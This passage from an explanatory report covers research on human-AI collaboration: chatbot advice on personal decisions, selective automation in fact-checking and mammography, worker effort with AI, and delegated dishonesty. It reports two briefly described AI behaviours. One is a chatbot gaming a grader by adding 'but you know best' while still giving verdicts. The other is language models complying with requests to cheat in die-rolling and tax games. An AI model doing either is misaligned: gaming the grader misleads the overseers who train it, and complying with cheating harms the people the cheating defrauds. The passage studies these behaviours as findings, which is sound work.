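Providers can resist this incentive by writing rules for their models, and they can use these rules to generate training examples. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company not to allow their use for "undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users "make their own best decisions" by clarifying their goals and giving critical feedback, without steering them towards an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also cites autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions rather than their own view of what is good for society. These principles are broad enough that a chatbot could respect all of them and still tell Ana to take the job, if she had asked for its opinion.

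OpenAI has also announced a more specific rule for "high-stakes personal decisions". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer'*, the company wrote that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should not answer, but should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

Such a rule makes sense because the right answer depends on what the person values, and the chatbot has only one side of the story. In Claude's conversations, possible false beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

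But withholding an opinion also overrides the user's wishes and could leave people without help they can't get elsewhere. A friend who thought the relationship was dangerous would say so. Sharma and colleagues accept that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. Medical emergencies also call for a clear instruction. Someone with a sudden, severe headache needs to be told to go to hospital, and a list of pros and cons could delay them. A provider therefore needs a way to distinguish questions about values from questions about danger, though a conversation about an abusive partner may involve both.

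A model could also follow the rule in wording only. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their AI grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained with such a grader might learn to add the phrase and keep giving verdicts.

None of the trials described here compared a chatbot that recommends a choice in personal decisions with one that declines to. The UK trial came closest. It compared actionable with general advice and found no reliable difference in whether people followed it, but both versions gave advice, and the instruction to be actionable only slightly increased the amount. To test OpenAI's rule, researchers could randomly assign people facing a real decision to a chatbot that recommends an option or one that only asks questions and sets out the arguments. They would need to record what each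 person was inclined to do beforehand and whom else they consulted, then ask months later whether they regretted the choice. They should also count how many people in the second group gave up and asked a different chatbot for an answer.

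## Sorting cases between people and AI

Most of the designs described so far have a person and an AI work together on every case. An organisation that handles thousands of similar cases can instead use *selective automation*, in which the AI decides some cases alone and the organisation sends the rest to people. For example, a hospital might let software clear scans that are almost certainly normal, or a website might let software label the most obvious falsehoods and leave doubtful claims to its fact-checkers.

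Sorting cases can work because an AI's accuracy varies from case to case. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time on some cases and little better than chance on others. Consulting it on every case reduces accuracy when people overrule it on the near-certain ones, while letting it decide every case loses whatever people could have added on the doubtful ones.

### A rule for dividing the cases

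*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) turned this idea into a rule for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The rule requires these probabilities to be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 70% of the statements the AI rates as 70% likely to be true are true.

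An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, the larger of the two numbers. It is as reliable at *x* = 0.05, where it answers "false", as at *x* = 0.95. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing *x* and using whatever else she knows or can find out. Accuracy is highest when the designer automates the cases where max{*x*, 1 − *x*} is larger than *V*(*x*) and gives the rest to a person.

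Two cases with invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 0.95 probability of being true, and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time. The AI alone is right 95% of the time, so the designer should automate these cases, because asking people would add 70 errors per thousand. Now suppose the AI gives a statement a probability of 0.60, and people who see that figure are right 70% of the time. The AI alone would be right only 60% of the time, so a person should decide.

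The case at 0.95 is odd because people could have matched the AI by copying its answer. Someone who correctly combined the AI's probability with her own knowledge would never do worse than the AI alone, so automating would save time but not improve accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a reason to automate only if people use the AI's answer badly, and it would stop being one if training or a better interface corrected this.

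To estimate *V*(*x*), a designer can show people the AI's probability on a sample of cases with known answers and record how often they are right at each value of *x*. The designer can then use that one curve to predict the accuracy of many ways of dividing the cases without trying each one. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If they see 0.7, they must do equally well whether the AI rated every case in the group at 0.7 or half at 0.5 and half at 0.9.

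### Whether to show the AI's probability

The designer must also decide what to show people on the cases they receive. This choice depends on whether *V*(*x*) is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

Suppose the AI rates half of these cases at 0.50 and half at 0.70. People who see the exact figures are right 68% of the time on the first half and 74% on the second, or 71% on average. If the designer tells them only that the group averages 0.60, they are right 70% of the time. On a graph of *V*(*x*), 71% is the midpoint of the line joining the two exact-figure results, one point above the curve. When *V*(*x*) is convex, such a midpoint is never below the curve, so full disclosure is always at least as good as blurring the figures.

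The curve could look different if a confident AI made people stop trying. If people who saw 0.70 became so careless that they were right only 70% of the time, the average would fall to 69%, and hiding the exact figures would be better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people tried less and performed worse with a more precise AI, so this could happen.

### The fact-checking experiment

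In July 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 US adults to each judge whether 30 statements, written by other people from Wikipedia pages, were true. Participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated by comparing the model's raw scores with the known answers. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

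People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a statement a 0.5 probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5. But the estimated curve was roughly convex, so the drop in effort was not large enough to justify hiding the AI's probabilities.

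The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies on new participants in September 2024. Each person judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. For the policies with automation, accuracy includes the AI's own decisions.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
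| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat both the AI alone and people who saw the AI's probability for every statement. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added 0.2 percentage points, not a significant difference (p = 0.44). This is because people received only the statements the AI was unsure about, and they learn little from hearing that a statement is 45% or 60% likely to be true.

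Dividing the cases also saved time. People spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement under the best policy, counting the statements that nobody had to read, compared with about 45 seconds when they decided every statement while seeing the AI's probability.

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result, but the best and worst policies were only six points apart, and the prediction for people who saw every probability was simply the accuracy of the July participants. The curve also implied that seeing the AI's probabilities would raise people's accuracy by 6.2 points if they decided every case, but the actual gain was 3.5 points. This is probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, so people without help do better than the curve suggests. That would violate the assumption that only the displayed probability matters.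 The predicted order of the policies was still correct in every comparison where the predicted difference was clear.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if people gave their own estimates in this task and a computer combined these with the AI's, the best formula would be right 75.3% of the time, barely above the 74.9% from dividing the cases. Recording a first judgement may still make people think.

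### The same calculation with a stronger AI

In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The estimate uses 5,000 of the statements, so the figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
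| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still receive about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over full automation. Most of those statements would be close to the cut-off, where people do only slightly better than the AI. Letting people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than three points, even though they could see Sol's probability for each statement.

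No one has tested these predictions on people working with Sol. They assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024, but people who knew how good the newer model was might follow it more often. The researchers also checked 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the reference answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and people may have even less to add.

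### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

The fact-checkers were members of the public, and experts might use an AI's probabilities better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, in some the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and in some both. The AI was trained on about 220,000 X-rays but had no access to the clinical histories.

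Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

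Clinical histories did bring radiologists' readings about 4% closer to the specialists' standard. They gave radiologists information that an X-ray can't show, such as whether the patient had a persistent cough. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, so it helps to know that a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely and its absence makes cancer more likely. However, the five specialists also had the histories when they set the standard, so some of the improvement may reflect both groups having read the same notes.

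The AI's probabilities, by contrast, came from the X-ray that the radiologist was already looking at. The researchers found that radiologists gave these probabilities too little weight compared with their own opinion. Radiologists also treated the probabilities as independent evidence, even though both they and the AI relied on much of the same information.

The second mistake can push estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%, and the AI reports 40%. She treats this as fresh evidence and raises her estimate, although the AI was probably reacting to the same shadow. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correctly combining the AI's prediction with their own information would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight would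 not have caused this, because someone who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Many more would have gone to assisted radiologists if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly.

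### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI

Both experiments found *under-response*, in which people move too little towards an AI's answer. People may do this because they overrate their own information or because they underrate the AI's, and the difference matters to anyone trying to correct it.

Among the fact-checkers, overconfidence was the main cause. True statements made up 29% of those they called definitely false, and false statements made up 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight the fact-checkers gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

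The radiologists' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. In a model where the correct weight for each source is 1, they gave their own reading 0.87 and the AI 0.26. The fact-checkers gave their own information 1.6 and the AI 0.8, so their main mistake was relying too much on their own information. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, because the two groups also did different tasks with different AIs.

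If that is right, the same training will not suit everyone. Fact-checkers would need feedback on how often they are wrong when they feel sure, and radiologists would need evidence of how often the AI is right. In an interview for Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggested training people to combine probabilities and building AI that focuses on information its users don't have. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist, because it would not repeat what she can already see.

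### Sorting mammograms by risk

An organisation can also use an AI's score to decide how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, according to The Hospitalist.

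Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the system reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The researchers had to wait two years to learn whether it also missed fewer. They did this by counting *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

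| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with the AI, and it narrowly did so. The best estimate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's announcement presents the 12% as a benefit (82 interval cancers with the AI against 93 without it). It does establish that screening needed far less of radiologists' time without a large rise in missed cancers.

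The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if few women are spared a later diagnosis. Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the gain genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would show whether finding them early saved lives.

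The effect of sorting in MASAI also can't be separated from that of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both. Software already sorts mammograms this way in the Capital Region of Denmark, where it has chosen between one and two readers since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

A more recent trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without any radiologist. Researchers compared this system with ordinary double reading on the same roughly 31,000 women. With the AI system, radiologists read only about a third of the scans. The system found about 15% more cancers than double reading but also recalled about 15% more women for further tests, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

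The AI system and double reading together found 252 cancers. The AI system alone found 54 and double reading alone found 24, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Of the 24 that the AI system missed, 11 were on scans that the software had rated as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them. The other 13 were on scans that the system sent to radiologists. Automation was therefore responsible for fewer than half of the misses, and the AI system found 30 more cancers overall than double reading did.

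### Errors that cost different amounts and answers that people dispute

The rule for automating treats every error as equally bad. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, but recalls also frighten people and use up appointments. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled both kinds of error. AI reading alone missed the fewest cancers and produced the greatest health gains, but it also raised costs and led to about 4,100 false positives. Having AI assist radiologists was better value. A designer can account for these differences in *V*(*x*) by scoring each outcome instead of counting correct answers, if someone can say how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer.

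This method doesn't work when people dispute what the right answer is. Users of a website may disagree about whether a joke is hateful because they have different values. If the designer treats the majority view as correct, the AI will count as accurate whenever its answer matches the majority's. The resulting division of labour would look neutral but ignore the minority's objections. For a decision like Ana's, there is no set of past cases with known answers from which to estimate *V*(*x*).

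### Scores that stop meaning what they did

The rule also fails if the AI's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI is now right in only 85% of the cases it scores at 0.95. The hospital would keep automating them, because 0.95 is higher than the 0.88 it expects from people, even though people might now do better. Updates to the AI can cause the same problem, because a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version of a mammography AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, while the older one gave it to 87.1%.

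A designer can recalibrate the scores by comparing them with known answers, but automation makes those answers harder to collect, since nobody checks the automated cases. The designer could also send people a small random sample of the cases the AI is confident about. This would take some time and perhaps introduce a few errors, but it would reveal a fault sooner than waiting for the consequences would. In breast screening, for example, a missed cancer may not become apparent for two years.

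### Skill, and who chooses what to hand over

*V*(*x*) describes what people can do now. A radiologist who reads only doubtful scans for five years may become better at them, or may lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. The apparent fall in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors is a reason to take the risk of lost skill seriously, although its cause is uncertain. The first stage of the fact-checking experiment typically took participants about 45 minutes, which is too short to reveal such changes. If people's ability did decline, *V*(*x*) would fall, the rule would automate more cases, and people would get even less practice. To prevent this, an organisation could keep giving people some cases that the AI would decide more accurately, and accept the extra errors as part of training.

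The rule also assumes that a designer sorts the cases using the AI's score. In daily life, people usually decide what to delegate, and they do so before seeing any score. Ana might let an agent answer her routine email, unable to tell that one dull message about scheduling contains the deadline for her contract. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this situation mathematically. When cases look alike to a person in the model, that person must delegate all of them or none.

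The AI with the best overall accuracy is therefore not always the best one to delegate to. If people never let a booking agent arrange their business trips, its developer should tune it for the personal trips they do hand over, even if that makes it worse at business travel. The model is theoretical and has not been tested on users, but it implies that a developer needs to know which tasks people delegate, as well as how well the AI performs across all tasks.

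### Accountability and the wish for a human decision

If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can ask her what she saw, but no radiologist would have read the scans for the 11 cancers that the AI rated as low risk. The people responsible would be those who chose the software and set the threshold, and they would have to defend a policy rather than a judgement about one woman's scan. They might have a good defence, since the system found more cancers overall, but this would be little comfort to someone whose tumour a radiologist would have spotted. MASAI's design largely avoids this problem by having at least one radiologist read every scan, but it saves less time.

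Some people also want a human being to decide their case even if an AI would be more accurate, and some laws limit fully automated decisions. Requiring human decisions can reduce accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people decided every statement with the AI's probability in view than with the best division of cases between people and AI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated loss is 3.7 points. A right to a human decision would reduce accuracy less if people had to claim it, because only some would. Where a person must decide every case, the experiment's results support showing them the AI's view, and a rough indication worked as well as an exact probability.

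## Effort, incentives and responsibility at work

Dividing cases between people and AI works only if people examine the cases they receive. Suppose the clinic that offered Ana a job employs a recruiter, Ben, to check an AI's ratings of applicants. Reading an application properly takes him ten minutes, the AI is usually right, and his manager sees only the final shortlist. If he approves fifty ratings without reading the applications, months may pass before anyone notices.

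Economists study *effort crowd-out*, the fall in a person's own effort when AI output is available. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require a mistaken view of the machine. A worker could know exactly how often the AI fails and still decide that checking isn't worthwhile, because it takes effort every time and seldom changes the result.

### When checking is worth the effort

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who chooses what share of tasks to give to an AI (*d*) and how much effort to put into checking its work. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself. Write *w* for the chance that Ben gets a task right by hand, *a* for the AI's chance of getting it right, and *q* for the chance that his checking catches an error. His chance of success is then

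(1 − *d*)*w* + *d*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*qw*].

Doing a task by hand costs him *C* in effort. Checking costs him *k*, and both *k* and *q* rise as he checks more thoroughly. If the AI costs nothing to run, his expected cost is

(1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*k* + (1 − *a*)*qC*].

Ben gains *b* when a task succeeds and loses *l* when it fails. Checking the AI's work is therefore worth it to him when

(1 − *a*) × *q* × [(*b* + *l*)*w* − *C*] > *k*.

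The left side is the product of how often the AI is wrong, how often Ben would catch the error and what he would gain by redoing the task. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, its error rate falls from 35% to 5%, so checking is worth one-seventh as much to Ben but takes the same effort.

The employer has more at stake in each task than the employee and bears less of the effort. In the paper's illustrative example, the employee gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer's payoff is also reduced by 30% of the employee's effort. The employee is right 75% of the time when working by hand, and the AI is right 65% of the time. If a task done by hand takes 2 units of effort, the payoffs are as follows.

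| What Ben does | Chance of success | Ben's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Accepts the AI's work unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks the AI's work and catches 17% of errors | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Checks the AI's work and catches 54% of errors | 79% | 4.0 | 8.3 |

If Ben is a poor checker who catches only 17% of errors at full effort, he does best by not checking, and his employer would have been better off without the AI. If he is a good checker, both gain from the AI.

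A small difference in checking ability can also completely change how someone works. Suppose Ben is faster, and doing a task by hand takes him only 1 unit of effort. He does every task by hand if the most worthwhile amount of checking would catch 34% of the AI's errors, but gives every task to the AI if it would catch 35%. His payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks he delegates, so whichever method is slightly better for one task is better for all of them.

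Ben's jump from one method to the other happens where he is nearly indifferent between them (3.50 against 3.52), so a mild preference for either could outweigh the difference. The change becomes more gradual when Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount delegated, or let tasks vary in difficulty, but some employees still delegate in ways that harm the employer.

Improving an AI can worsen results when it becomes good enough that people accept its answers unchecked but is still less accurate than they are. If the faster Ben checks poorly, he works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time but accepts its answers unchecked when it is right 70% of the time. His chance of success then falls from 75% to 70%. Once the AI is more accurate than he is, accepting its answers unchecked gives better results than working by hand.

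The model also overstates the value of checking, because it assumes that Ben never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Real people often do, as the radiologists and fact-checkers did when they moved too little towards the AI's answers. The model has also barely been applied to real data. Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

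### Who should have the final say

An employer can also influence effort by choosing whether the employee or the AI makes the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines this choice when employer and employee want different things, such as when a lorry driver wants to drive through a friend's town.

In their model, the employee finds a good option with probability *e*, which depends on her effort, and the AI finds one with probability *E*. She prefers an option that gives the employer only a fraction α of the best possible payoff. The AI prefers the employer's best option, which gives her a fraction β of what her favourite would. Whoever has authority chooses first, and the other's suggestion counts only if the first has found nothing. If the best possible payoff is 1, the employer expects

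*eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the employee decides, and

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if the AI decides.

The employee works harder when she has authority because she can act on whatever she finds. With a simple cost of effort, she chooses *e* = 1 − *Eβ* when she decides and *e* = 1 − *E* when the AI does. The table applies these formulas to an employee whose interests are close to the employer's (α = 0.9) but who gets only half as much from the employer's favourite option as from her own (β = 0.5). Payoffs are out of 100.

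| How often the AI finds the best option | Her effort if she decides | Employer's payoff | Her effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% of the time | 75% | 80 | 50% | 73 |
| 95% of the time | 53% | 92 | 5% | 95 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the employer worse off than no AI, because it reduces the employee's effort by more than it contributes. The loss is smaller if she keeps the final say. The AI that succeeds 95% of the time should decide, even though she then stops trying. (A simplified condition in the paper inverts a ratio and implies that the AI should always decide under this cost of effort, which contradicts the paper's own payoff formulas.)

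An employer might therefore choose a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep employees putting in effort. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that she works hard to decide first. Both ideas depend on effort responding strongly to the AI's quality, and both assume that the employer can't just pay for effort. In the basic model, the AI also never gives a wrong answer, because it either finds the best option or reports nothing.

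### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and judge the candidates on maths ability alone. He could check their decisions because the applications came from an international survey that had measured people's maths ability. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which they had.

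Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI, who improved as they learned to work with it. These effects came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the worse AI's advice but did harm by departing from its advice when the AI was perfect.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter investigates a candidate only when the AI leaves enough doubt. If a right decision is worth 1 and investigating subtracts 0.1, she investigates candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI puts more candidates outside that range, and she gets some of them wrong because she doesn't investigate them. But the model assumes that investigating always leads to the right answer, which makes the harm from lost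 effort look as large as possible.

In a retrospective, the HBS AI Institute says the study has serious implications for anyone in charge of systems where people and AI share responsibility. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the accuracy figures, which he calculated from the paper's regression results by assuming the model was linear.

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
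|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, recruiters with the good AI were one point less accurate than those with the worse AI and slightly more accurate than those with no AI. They were almost 11 points less accurate than the good AI alone. Each decision was a yes or a no, so they must have overruled the AI in at least that share of cases, usually wrongly. People who intervened that often are poorly described as "asleep". Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to make them more attentive.

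He also doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate. It was only just significant on the measure that Dell'Acqua planned in advance, which took recruiters' confidence into account. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases, such as "very well" instead of "well", as well as in stated accuracy, so the wording may have affected the result. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

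His critique is convincing on accuracy, at least for a task in which only maths ability counted. In ordinary hiring, a recruiter may get information from an interview or a phone call that the AI lacks, so a loss of effort would do more harm. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that a better AI reduces effort than that employers should buy a worse one. In the fact-checking experiment, the drop in effort was too small even to justify hiding the AI's probabilities.

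Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which an AI took over routine work and screened out uninterested customers. Skilled agents benefited most, because the remaining cases were harder. But in customer support, suggested replies helped novices most, while the performance of highly skilled agents fell slightly. According to the review, these agents may have relied too much on the AI or failed to adapt its suggestions to what they knew. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of how closely the agents read the suggestions.

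### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also make it easier to get something dishonest done without feeling responsible for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

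The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Rules: stating what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Examples: choosing data to train the program | about 50% |
| Goals: setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

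In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way. Köbis and colleagues argue that examples and goals let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" must know that she is asking for a lie.

The 15% figure probably overstates the change in people's honesty, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating, and some may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. But changing the labels on the dial made little difference, and the fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules can't be due to vagueness. The amounts of money were tiny, so the experiments are weak evidence of how someone who could lose a job by cheating would behave.

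People now usually instruct AI in ordinary language. When participants wrote such instructions, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. In the die game, they didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents, and the difference was small in a similar game about declaring income for tax.

The agents differed far more in how they responded to the requests. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Newer models may refuse more often, but an employer who replaces a human assistant with an AI could lose someone who would have objected.

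### Responsibility for moral choices

People may also delegate a decision because they find it unpleasant, even when they gain nothing from the outcome. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between two real donations, which would buy either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, and those who delegated would never learn the result.

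In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was another participant. In a larger experiment in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% for an AI and 18% for another participant. These results seem to conflict with surveys in which people object to machines making moral decisions, but objecting to the idea is easier than making a hard choice oneself.

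Participants in the larger experiment also rated, on a five-point scale, how well AI can make moral decisions. Those who could delegate to an AI rated it 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think that people convinced themselves the AI was better at moral decisions to justify handing over a real responsibility.

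The effect is small, and even the highest rating was below the middle of the scale. Participants might also have reasoned that researchers wouldn't let a bad AI decide where real money went. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially when the delegate was an AI, but they may have wanted less responsibility to begin with. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, though it was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

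If an employee can blame the AI, he has less reason to check it. Suppose that in the earlier example Ben can blame the AI for a failed task, and so loses 2 instead of 6. Catching an error and redoing the work is then worth 5.5 to him instead of 8.5, but his employer still loses as much as before when a task fails.

### What an employer can change

One obvious remedy is to give people enough time. When Huang and colleagues limit the effort available to employees in their model, some no longer have enough to work by hand, and those who are bad at checking the AI's work accept it instead. None of the experiments in this section varied how much time people had to check.

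An employer could also plant known errors among the AI's answers. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the employer adds errors to another 5%, Ben will meet about twice as many errors. Checking becomes roughly twice as valuable to him if he gets the same credit for catching a planted error as a real one. His employer also learns what share of the planted errors he catches, which it couldn't tell from a shortlist. The employer would have to remove any planted errors he missed before they affected an applicant, and the results would overstate how well he catches real errors if the planted ones were easier to spot.

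Huang and colleagues model a related incentive, a reward for visible checking. In their model, the reward makes more employees check and reduces the harm from careless delegation. In a real office, however, Ben might earn the reward by opening every application and scrolling to the bottom without reading it.

Credit for overrides needs similar care. Penda's left-in-red rate, for example, counted against officers even when they were right to reject an alert. But rewarding every override would encourage the kind of interference that made Dell'Acqua's recruiters much less accurate. A fairer scheme would reward correct overrides and penalise needless ones. Employers could do this with cases whose answers are known, as long as the AI is right in some of them. The studies here did not test such a scheme.

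Employers might instead monitor how often people follow the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 450 workers, hired through the freelance site Upwork in July 2025, sorted images with AI advice. An HR specialist's feedback helped decide which 30% would get a second job at double pay, and the experiment varied what the specialist could see. In one condition, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy, not how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The design addresses the risk that monitored workers may reject good advice because they think following an AI looks bad.

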